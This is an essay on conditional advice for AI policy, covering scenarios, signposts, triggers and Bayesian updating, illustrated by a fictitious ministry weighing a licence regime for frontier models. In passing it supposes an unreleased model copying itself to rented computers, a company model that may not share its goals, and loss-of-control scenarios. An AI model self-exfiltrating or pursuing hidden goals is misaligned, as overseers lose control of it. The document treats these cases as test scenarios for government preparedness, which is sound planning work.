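# Conditional Advice with Signposts and Triggers for AI Strategy

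## What conditional advice is and where the form came from

Conditional advice gives an action for each of several possible futures and the observations that should prompt a change of plan. A single-point recommendation gives one course of action and no conditions for abandoning it. Intelligence analysts, oil companies, army planners and flood engineers developed the parts of conditional advice over about seventy years, mostly independently. AI companies have used a version of it in their safety policies since 2023.

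In a fictitious example, a government ministry must decide whether to build a licensing regime for the most capable AI models, under which a developer would need a permit before releasing one. The regime would take 12 months to set up. The ministry's advisers think AI progress may be slow (probability 0.3), steady (0.5), or rapid because AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems (0.2). These are prior probabilities, meaning the advisers' judgment before any further observations.

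The advisers could write this:

> The ministry should build the licensing regime now. There is a one-in-five chance of rapid progress, and the regime takes a year to set up, so if the ministry waits for proof, it may start a year too late.

That is decent advice, and the advisers give a reason for it. A minister who reads the memo knows what to do now. But if progress turns out to be slow six months later, when the regime is half built, the minister can't tell from the memo whether to continue. With the same probabilities, the advisers could instead write the following.

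| Part | Wording in the ministry's advice |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Slow progress (0.3), steady progress (0.5), rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research (0.2). |
| Robust action | Whatever happens, require the three largest developers to report how much of their research AI systems carry out, and hire a small team to check the reports. Start this month. |
| Contingent action | Under rapid progress, build the licensing regime. Under steady progress, hold off and reopen the question at each annual budget. Under slow progress, do not build it. |
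| Signpost | The share of research projects at each developer that AI systems run without a person directing them, which the ministry's team measures every quarter. |
| Action trigger | The share passes one half at any of the three developers. The ministry starts building the regime within 30 days. |
| Reassessment trigger | A developer refuses the team access, or its figures and the team's differ by more than a factor of two. The minister calls the advisers together to reconsider the strategy. |
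| Person responsible for watching | The chief scientific adviser, who sends each reading to the minister in writing. |

A scenario here is a plausible, internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, which planners use to test choices rather than to predict. A robust action is worth taking in every scenario they consider, and a contingent action in only some of them. The reporting duty counts as robust because it is worthwhile even if progress is slow, when the ministry learns from it, at little expense, that it need not build the regime.

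An indicator is a defined quantity or event that people can observe and that they track over time. The ministry could track hundreds, from electricity use at data centres to engineers' salaries. A signpost is an indicator that somebody has chosen because it helps to tell which scenario is unfolding or whether the plan's assumptions still hold. How well an indicator separates the scenarios is its diagnosticity, and the measure of that is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one scenario divided by its probability under another:

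likelihood ratio = P(observation, given rapid progress) ÷ P(observation, given steady progress)

If the advisers think a share above one half is six times as probable under rapid progress as under steady progress, the ratio is 6. Rising sales of AI chips might be about equally probable under both, which puts the ratio near 1, so the ministry would learn almost nothing from record sales about which kind of progress is happening.

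A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a response agreed in advance must happen. An action trigger sets off a specific measure, while a reassessment trigger requires people to reconsider the strategy but leaves the outcome open. Lead time is the period between the signpost reaching its trigger and the point at which a response would come too late. The ministry needs at least 12 months of it. If AI research could go from half automated to a model that urgently needs licensing in only eight months, a trigger of one half is too high, and the ministry should lower it or start building at once. Conditional advice can therefore recommend acting today.

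Waiting has a downside and sometimes a benefit. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when a decision can wait for an observation. It is zero if no reading of the signpost would change what the ministry does.

Advice can also affect a decision-maker's strategic understanding, which is the ability to explain why a course was the right choice, to say when it would stop being right, and to choose sensibly in a case the advice did not cover. The minister with the one-paragraph memo may be able to do the first, since the memo gives a reason. The second is harder, because she would have to work out which fact the recommendation depends on. To test the third, suppose the largest developer moves its research to a neighbouring country, which neither version of the advice mentions. A minister who understood that the whole plan depends on knowing what happens inside the developers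 would realise that her signpost no longer gives her that information. It is an empirical question whether the longer document produces this understanding or only a minister who waits for a number to change.

### From warning lists to if-then commitments

The oldest part of conditional advice is the list of things to watch. In about 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing steps that the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, so that analysts and collectors would know what to look for. Grabo (2002) describes the method in *Anticipating Surprise*, the original text of which she wrote as a classified manual in the early 1970s. She specialised in strategic warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980. She says that analysts who used the method forecast North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's entry into the war, but that hardly anyone believed them.

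Grabo writes that ticking off items on an indicator list "has never produced warning", and that the most useful thing about a list may be what analysts learn while they compile it. She also held that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned, which is a good reason for the last row of the ministry's table. An indicator list was only half of conditional advice, because it gave analysts things to watch without an agreed response to any of them.

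The technique later became part of general training for analysts. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009 edition) offers structured methods to counter fixed mind-sets and the limits of human judgment when information is incomplete or ambiguous. A companion volume, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), recommends "indicators or signposts of change" to analysts who have covered one subject for so long that they may miss the meaning of small shifts. Both primers treat signposts as an aid to the analyst's own thinking, which is close to Grabo's view of their use.

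Scenarios have a separate origin. Herman Kahn brought the word into planning in the 1950s, in military studies at RAND, the American research institute. The oil company Shell took up the practice in the early 1970s. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning at Shell's French company, concentrated on plausible stories about how the business world around Shell might develop rather than on prediction. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and occasionally huge. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats his point that forecasts tend to fail just when a company needs them most, ahead of the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete.

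RAND joined the watching to the acting. Davis (1989), in *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, proposed that the United States run a core strategy alongside one for shaping its environment and another for hedging against surprises. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, then set out a procedure in five steps, which they had developed on long-range plans for the US Army:

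1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes in the plan.
2. Ask which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Define signposts that would clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption from failing (or to bring the failure about, if that would be welcome).
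5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for a failure it cannot prevent.

Their signpost is "an event or threshold", so one word covers what the ministry's table splits into signpost and trigger.

The procedure includes a test for whether an action can wait. The planner asks whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing and, if so, whether the warning will come early enough for the action to take effect. If it will, the organisation may hold off. Waiting without a likely warning is safe only if the organisation can act quickly once the assumption has failed. The ministry would need 12 months to set up a licensing regime, so it can justify waiting only if its signpost moves a year ahead of the danger.

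Dewar and colleagues take their best illustration from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at Shell. The company was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to take gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high. European governments had informally agreed to limit Soviet gas to 35 percent of their markets, and prices might fall if better relations between the Soviet Union and the West weakened that limit. Shell's planners therefore wrote a scenario, the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union opened up and the limit fell. For signposts, they looked for people who might lead such a change, and picked out the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Meanwhile, Shell had worked to cut the cost of the platform and had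 declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

Nearly every part of the ministry's table has a counterpart in that story. However, the story is weaker evidence that the form works than it first appears. Schwartz presents it as a success, but Dewar and colleagues note that he gives no specific details of what Shell did once the signposts moved. They presume that Shell followed its plan. The actions they can document are hedges, which Shell took because the scenario was plausible, before any signpost had shown whether it would happen. In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the 1993 study, Dewar acknowledges that the method is driven by the need to face uncertainties explicitly and honestly, not by the plan's chance of success.

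Dutch water planners came to conditional advice by a different route, after new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced them to revise plans based on the old ones. They began to ask first under what conditions a flood defence would fail, and then used scenarios to judge when those conditions might arrive. Their plans became sequences of measures, with signals for moving from one to the next. In AI, the form dates from 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and other developers followed with their own policies. These policies rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that stated safeguards will be in place if an AI model reaches a stated capability, which serves as an action trigger.

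### Why AI strategy invites the form

In a stable world, a single recommendation takes less work and is often good enough. Dewar and colleagues call it reasonable to plan for one most likely future in a period as predictable as they judged the Cold War to have been. AI strategy lacks that stability, and it is also impossible to see what would have happened under a different policy. If the ministry builds its licensing regime and no disaster follows, the minister cannot tell whether licensing prevented one or none was coming.

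The same gap affects any judgment of planning methods. Dewar and colleagues concede that following one plan over the years cannot prove that the method behind it works unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They instead asked whether planners found the method useful and declared it a success on that measure, which is weak evidence because they invented the method. Conditional advice doesn't show what would have happened under another plan either, but it does provide some claims that can be checked along the way, such as whether the share passed one half, whether the chief scientific adviser reported it, and whether building began within 30 days.

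Forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work differ by decades, and Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI risk, has collected reasons to doubt that a minister could pick the best one. Grace and colleagues surveyed a large number of AI experts and found answers so far apart that few could be near the truth. The answers also shifted with the wording of the questions. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus found that the predictions only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, working from a different set of AI questions, thought the site's forecasters had done better than that, but agreed that AI questions are harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction, and gave them incentives to persuade each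 other. After months of debate, the two groups still had not converged on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Those results are some years old, and forecasters may have improved, but the ministry's own 0.2 probability of rapid progress is no firmer than the numbers in such exercises. The single-point memo relies on that estimate permanently, whereas advisers using the conditional version can correct it with later readings. They still need some view of the odds to decide where to set a trigger and how much to spend while they wait.

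Anthropic reasoned similarly about its own research before it had a scaling policy. According to Convergence Analysis, the company sorted possible futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios by how hard it will be to make AI systems safe. It chose to work in all three on better safety techniques and better ways of measuring how safe a system is. In the optimistic scenario, the measurements would show that the systems are safe. In the pessimistic one, failure of the techniques would be a key sign that the problem has no solution, and the measurements would help convince everyone else. Both lines of work are robust actions in the ministry's sense, and failure of the techniques is a signpost. The company attached no trigger to that signpost, since it did not specify how much failure would count, by what date, or who would decide.

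## Scenarios: how a set is built and which actions hold across it

The ministry's three scenarios differ only in how fast AI progresses. That may be enough for deciding when to build a licensing regime, but other conditions could make the regime useless, such as the developers being in another country. A better set of scenarios would also vary those conditions.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or a probability that it will, and anyone can score it afterwards. The ministry's figure of 0.2 for rapid progress is a forecast. A scenario includes no such claim. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five accounts of the world in 2030 to test their policies against, and treats the likelihood of each as out of scope. Forecasts and scenarios differ in how people use them, since a forecast can also take the form of a story. According to the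 AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group's earlier narrative *AI 2027* was a forecast.

A threat model is narrower than a scenario because it traces how one particular harm could come about. For an attack on a power grid, it would cover who would use AI to break in, what help they would need, and where a safeguard could stop them. A scenario describes the world in which the attack happens. In "Slow Burn", one of the UK's five scenarios, defenders generally keep pace with attackers who use AI, while in "Open Frontier" the attackers pull ahead. The same attack is therefore a nuisance in the first scenario but causes widespread harm in the second.

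### From axes to scenarios

Planners begin with the uncertainties that would change the decision and turn each into an axis with two ends. Three axes give eight combinations, and each further axis doubles the number. The ministry's advisers might ask whether AI systems do most AI research, whether the ministry has legal authority over the leading developers, and whether anyone can download a model nearly as capable as the best. The first question separates the rapid scenario from the slow and steady ones, but does not distinguish between those two.

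| | AI does most AI research | Developers within legal reach | Near-best model downloadable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike out |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Keep |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Strike out |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Keep |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Merge with 8 |
| 7 | No | No | No | Keep |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Merge with 6 |

The advisers strike out combinations 2 and 4 because they expect a developer with automated research to leave the public copies far behind. They merge 6 and 8 because a strong model's country of origin matters less once the model is in circulation. Both decisions are judgment calls, and the first could easily be wrong, since companies that give their models away might automate their research too. Five scenarios remain. For each, the advisers write a page or two on how the world got there, which is a further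 check on whether the parts fit together.

Planners call this method morphological analysis, and two of the published AI sets come from larger versions of it. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 from five axes with two outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team compared every outcome with every other and removed the incoherent combinations. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they judged most diverse and informative.

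The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cut a list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no parameters, which make 512 combinations. That is too many to weigh one at a time, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that could not go together. For instance, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as so urgent. Excluding that pair eliminated 128 combinations. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types.

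The Centre for Future Generations also cut some scenarios for reasons unrelated to consistency. It dropped the futures in which very powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable; it did not think the dropped futures were unlikely. That is a fair choice for a set meant to prepare governments for trouble, but a minister who used the set to decide whether to permit such models would not see the good outcomes.

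### What the published sets offer a decision-maker

RAND has published eight scenarios for the geopolitical effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. According to the summary on geopolitic.ro (2025), centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", while decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China, in "Cold War 2". In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

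*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five finished scenarios, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario has two endings. In "The Plateau", progress stalls until the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave and society gets time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and within months outsiders remove its safeguards. These very different endings share the same first two years, so it is hard to tell early on which one is coming.

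The four scenarios of Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are of a different kind. The two work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in human extinction by default. Their scenarios are four ways in which governments might respond:

- an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI, after countries have built the means to enforce one;
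- a US national project that races for control of the technology;
- light regulation of private companies, much as now;
- a standoff in which countries keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

They rate each for four risks (loss of control over AI, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule) and conclude that only the halt is acceptable.

| Set | What separates the scenarios | What it offers by way of action |
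|---|---|---|
| RAND, eight | Centralisation of AGI development; who gains power | Meant to stimulate policymakers' thinking |
| Centre for Future Generations, five | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Five areas where resilience is needed, with policy recommendations in the full study |
| Government Office for Science, five | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | None, by design; departments test their own policies |
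| Barnett and Scher, four | How governments respond to AI | One favoured response, and research questions matched to each scenario |

The Government Office for Science assumes no intervention by the UK government in any scenario, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes, whereas Barnett and Scher's scenarios are themselves policies. The national project is an option for an American president, but a circumstance to plan around for the ministry, which has no say in it. A set that mixes options with circumstances can mislead a decision-maker into preparing for something she could have prevented, or counting on a choice that belongs to someone else. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) also compares six strategies rather than six futures, though it ends with several "no-regret" steps, another name for robust actions.

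The UK set is the most useful of these to the ministry, and it exposes a gap in the ministry's plan. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both get the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. In Slow Burn, harm stays limited. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as closed ones, and malicious use is widespread. The ministry plans not to build the licensing regime if progress is slow. That suits Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier slow progress still brings many of the harms that licences are meant to prevent, often through models that a national regulator can no longer recall.

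### Sorting actions into robust and contingent

Once advisers have a set of scenarios, they can ask whether each proposed action would be worthwhile in all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, does this for AI policy. It sorts policies by how much each depends on when advanced AI arrives. For governments, the robust group contains technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. These remain useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, or by a quite different technical route, because they are general capacities that don't depend on one kind of system. The contingent group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that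 advanced AI will arrive soon, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers, which assumes that it will arrive much later.

The ministry can do the same with the five scenarios that remain from its three axes. The entries record whether the advisers think an action is worth its cost.

| Action | 1: rapid, developers at home | 3: rapid, developers abroad | 5: slower, developers at home | 7: slower, developers abroad | 6 and 8: slower, models downloadable |
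|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers report automated research | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hire a team that can test AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agree which agency leads in an AI emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build the licensing regime | Yes | No | Not yet | No | No |

The reporting duty was robust when the scenarios differed only in speed. It fails in two of the five columns here, where the developers are abroad and the ministry can't order them to report. The small team is still useful if its members can test models as well as check reports, since they can test any released model wherever it was made. For later decisions, the advisers can keep the original three scenarios rather than use all five, and record, as Dewar and colleagues would recommend, that the plan assumes the developers stay within the ministry's jurisdiction. They then need a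 signpost for that assumption.

An action can often be split into preparation, which is robust, and activation, which is contingent. Sarma and colleagues say that governments can wait for observed job losses before paying out extra unemployment support, but cannot wait to arrange the money, retraining places and legislation, which takes years. The ministry could likewise draft its licensing law now and wait to pass it, since little is lost if nobody uses the draft. If drafting accounts for five of the twelve months, the ministry would then need only seven months' warning.

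Calling an action "robust" can also hide a disagreement. Sarma and colleagues hold that support for domestic AI research, computing infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the timeline, because these investments take years to mature and stopping and restarting them is expensive. Barnett and Scher say that racing between countries and companies makes catastrophe more likely, and would see some of the same spending as dangerous. Both could be reasoning correctly from their own scenarios. RAND's sorting is based on different arrival times for advanced AI, while Barnett and Scher mainly worry that nobody will be able to control it. An action is robust only relative to a set of axes, so a minister told that something is worth doing in any case should ask which cases the advisers considered.

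### If none of the scenarios comes true

A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten independent details and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) concludes that investing for one scenario is a poor bet, even if it is the most likely one. It notes that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19.

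Their alternative, developed in the AI Governance Taskforce of the organisation Arcadia Impact, borrows from defence planning. A government lists the things it may need to be able to do and checks each against many scenarios. The team proceeded as follows:

1. It collected 28 scenarios of four kinds: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no axes structured each kind, and where several scenarios fitted one combination the team took the more severe.
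2. It listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI model.
3. For a given capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
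4. A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. Under the no-regret rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios that call for it and in which its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2.

Because the rule comes last, governments with different attitudes to risk can use the same ratings. One government might count only capabilities that have no substitute, while another might count only those that decisively change the outcome.

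The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice by the team itself rather than by a panel of experts. International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked highest under nearly every rule. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would fail if it lacked any one of 12 of the 13 capabilities. The team also found that the shortfall between what was needed and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62 percent) than for cyberattacks (36 percent).

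Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative. They are more hopeful about the agreement between rules, which, if it held up in a full study, would let a government act before deciding how much risk to accept. There is reason to doubt that agreement too, because four of the five rules require an effectiveness score of at least 2 and so were likely to produce similar rankings. Under the one rule that requires a 3, mobilising institutions qualifies in only 4 percent of scenarios, and cutting off deployed models rises to first place, at 32 percent.

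The method still uses scenarios, but as test cases, which don't have to come true to be useful. If officials imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, they can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency act. Any gaps they find are real even if that escape never happens. This is a good answer to the objection that the scenarios are improbable, and it applies equally to the ministry's robust actions. It helps less with the contingent ones. The team acknowledges that its method identifies the capabilities a government should hold but sets no triggers for when to invest in those that only some futures require.

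A harder worry to answer is that the set may not include the future that arrives. US homeland-security planners derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and this skewed the list. The UK's own sets show a milder form of the problem. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) sets out the 2023 scenarios, which had titles such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". In 2026 the office added "Augmented Growth", in which AI keeps improving and the economy booms while people stay involved in most work. It was the only scenario with entirely new themes, and the office added it to balance risks with opportunities.

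Mengesha and colleagues reply that planners who fix their axes in advance at least declare their bias, though another team would choose other axes. The same holds when an AI system drafts the scenarios, since somebody still has to choose the axes or leave the choice to the system. The team checked its scenarios against the UK's five worlds and found that each could occur in at least two of them, although the library fits the "Take-Off" world better than "Slow Burn". This check would reveal a crisis that fits none of the UK's worlds, but not one that the team had failed to imagine. The ministry's best protection is probably to admit that its list is incomplete and to reopen the plan if a run of readings fits none of its scenarios.

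### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The ministry's advisers assign probabilities to their scenarios, but many planners would not. The Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculation will not resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possibilities is unknown. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma's group would choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

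However, leaving out the numbers still gives the scenarios implicit weights. In the Arcadia pilot every scenario counts equally, so a capability that helps in 7 of 28 scores 0.25. If the team added four variants of a crisis in which it helps, the score would rise to 11 out of 32, or 0.34, though nothing in the world had changed. Mengesha and colleagues admit this and call the absence of weights a stance rather than neutrality, but they argue that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

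Whether that defence works depends on the cost of the action. Hiring a small team is cheap enough to justify without agreed odds. Licensing is expensive, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that an appeal to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Suppose the licensing regime costs 10 units and would prevent losses of 40 under rapid progress and none otherwise. Leaving aside what the ministry might learn by waiting, building now pays if

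40 × P(rapid progress) > 10, that is, if P(rapid progress) > 0.25.

The advisers' estimate of 0.2 is just below the 0.25 threshold, while a colleague who believed 0.3 would start building today. They don't need to agree on an exact probability, only on whether it is above or below 0.25. Even that is difficult here, and a minister who saw the calculation would know how close the decision was. Without any view of the odds, she would have no way to choose between building and waiting.

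### Testing a policy by writing its success

Scenario planners usually start with a set of futures and see how an action fares in each. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with the policy instead, and having its advocate write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the advocate asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their own incentives. If the advocate can't write such a scenario, the group regards that as a serious warning.

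Writing a scenario of how the US government should act led the group to change one of its own plans. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. It went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop the technology. If the group had only listed recommendations, it could have included the pause without noticing this dependency.

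The AI Futures Project accepts that one good story is a minimum standard and does not show that a policy is good overall. People tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely, so the writer may overrate the chances of the detailed future and neglect the many others in which the policy fails. The project therefore recommends writing several scenarios from different starting points. Writing detailed scenarios complements testing a policy against many futures, because a planner can run such tests without noticing that the policy would not work as designed in any of them.

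The ministry's licensing regime has this kind of flaw. Its advisers want it for rapid progress, so they would have to write that story. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its most dangerous model internally to speed up its research fifty-fold, though it is unsure whether the model shares its goals. The AI Futures Project uses the episode to argue that a liability law would fall far short of addressing the problem. A permit required only before a model's release would not address it either, because the company has not released this model. The advisers would have to extend the permit to internal use.

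## Indicators: what makes an observation tell scenarios apart

Extending the permit to internal use creates a practical problem, because outsiders see least of the models that a company has not released. The ministry's advisers need indicators that would differ under slow, steady and rapid progress. Most AI news doesn't help them distinguish these scenarios. For example, new models would keep setting records on popular exams even under slow progress, so a new record doesn't confirm rapid progress, although people who expect rapid progress take it that way.

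### Drawing up the list and cutting it down

Intelligence analysts have a routine for choosing what to watch. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from a firm that sells the method, gives these steps:

1. Write a set of mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table.
2. For each scenario, think of the events and activities that it would make visible, and list them down the left side.
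3. Rate every indicator against every scenario, on a five-step scale from highly likely to highly unlikely to appear.
4. Sort the indicators so that the most diagnostic come first, and check that each scenario has enough of them.
5. Strike out the indicators that few scenarios make unlikely.
6. Track the rest and add new ones as events unfold.

Rating each indicator against all the scenarios is the main way to find the ones that tell the scenarios apart. An adviser who believes in rapid progress could name twenty things it would cause, but many of them would also happen if progress were slow. The ministry's table might begin like this. In it, "leads" means that an AI system runs a project without a person directing it.

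| Candidate indicator, within a year | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a popular public test | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Strike out |
| Sales of AI chips reach a new high | Likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Strike out |
| A leading developer halves its planned spending on training | Possible | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Keep |
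| AI leads half of one laboratory's AI research | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely | Keep |

The list of indicators needs regular review. Pherson Associates warn that an outdated list can reinforce analysts' biases, encourage them to discard new evidence and falsely reassure the people who rely on their analysis. Those being monitored may also learn which indicators the analysts use and adapt. A developer that knew the ministry's list could put a person nominally in charge of each project, and the measured share of AI-led research would fall without any change in the work. The advisers might therefore review the list every six months, and again after any reading that surprises them.

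American agencies trained analysts in such techniques for years without measuring whether they helped. For a RAND pilot study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed 63 reports that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council issued in 2013 and 2014. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios, and only three contained a set of indicators. The reports that used a technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. In the others, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue.

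Some scenario papers described their indicators so generally that the reviewers thought they would be hard to detect or measure, and many gave no concrete sign of which scenario was becoming more likely. The reviewers also thought a scenario paper had limited value unless somebody kept tracking its findings. Only one of the CIA assessments in their sample did this for an earlier paper.

Artner and colleagues relied on their own judgment of quality and did not check whether any of the forecasts came true. Selection is also a problem, since an analyst who has decided to write about several futures will naturally cover more of them. The few controlled experiments they found had mixed results. In one pair, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other. There is some reason to think the routine broadens what analysts consider, but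 little evidence that it makes them right more often.

Artner and colleagues also warn that indicator lists draw on precedent, which may give no sign of a sharp break. This problem is serious for AI. Analysts watching for a coup can study earlier coups, but the ministry has no earlier case of AI taking over AI research.

### How far a reading should move the odds

Verbal ratings are enough to rule out useless indicators, but the advisers need at least rough numbers to decide what to believe after a reading. "Highly unlikely" might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If an event is nearly certain under rapid progress and "highly unlikely" under another scenario, the likelihood ratio is about 10 with the first meaning and about 1,000 with the second.

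Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability:

P(scenario, given observation) = P(scenario) × P(observation, given scenario) ÷ P(observation)

The last term is the overall probability of the observation. The advisers get it by multiplying each scenario's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that scenario, then adding the products. They choose the indicator "AI leads half of a laboratory's AI research within a year" and give it a probability of 0.05 under slow progress, 0.3 under steady progress and 0.9 under rapid progress.

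| | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Probability of the observation under the scenario | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | |
| The two multiplied | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.345 |
| Probability after seeing it | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.52 | |
| Probability after a year without seeing it | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.03 | |

If the advisers see it, the probability of rapid progress rises from 0.20 to 0.18 ÷ 0.345, or 0.52. If the year passes without it, the probability falls to 0.03. The licensing regime is worth building only if that probability is above 0.25, so either result would make the minister's decision much clearer than it is now.

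The advisers had guessed at a likelihood ratio of 6 between rapid and steady progress. With the deadline and the probabilities written down, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. If the event doesn't happen by the deadline, that is stronger evidence for steady progress, because its absence is seven times as probable under steady progress (0.7) as under rapid progress (0.1). But the ministry has to wait the whole year to confirm that absence, whereas the event could happen next month.

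These figures depend on how the advisers imagine steady progress, and Sarma and colleagues give a reason to doubt the 0.3. They point out that more automation of AI research may only keep progress going at its present pace, rather than speed it up. If so, AI could well lead half the research under steady progress. Raising the 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the probability of rapid progress after the observation from 0.52 to 0.36. Raising it to 0.9 lowers that probability to 0.28, which is still above the ministry's threshold of 0.25. But at 0.9 the observation cannot separate steady from rapid progress and only makes slow progress improbable, so the minister would be building the regime mostly because her starting estimate was so close to the threshold.

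A more common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the laboratory in question also stops hiring junior researchers, and that a hiring freeze, taken by itself, has the same three probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9. An adviser who treats the two observations as independent multiplies the probabilities together:

0.2 × 0.9² ÷ (0.3 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9²) = 0.78

A third such observation would bring the adviser's estimate to 0.92, and the minister would think the matter almost settled. But a laboratory where AI leads half the research would probably stop hiring juniors in any scenario. The adviser therefore needs the probability of a hiring freeze given both the scenario and the first observation. If that probability is 0.8 under slow progress, 0.9 under steady progress and 0.95 under rapid progress, the second observation raises the estimate only from 0.52 to 0.54.

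This mistake is easy to make with AI indicators because many of them have a common cause. A stronger model raises test scores, company revenue and the number of alarming headlines at once. To guard against the mistake, the advisers can ask, for each new observation, whether knowing the others would have made them surprised not to see it, and how surprised.

### Which observations would change informed minds

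The ministry's advisers invented their three probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out more systematically which observations would change people's minds about AI. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for plausible events that would significantly change that estimate. An event counted as plausible if it had at least a 10 percent chance of happening.

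The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that anyone could later settle. One is whether AI systems will take certain basic powers away from people by 2030. The answer is yes if, for instance, AI systems prevent at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This criterion is far more precise than most indicators in the intelligence reports that Artner and colleagues reviewed.

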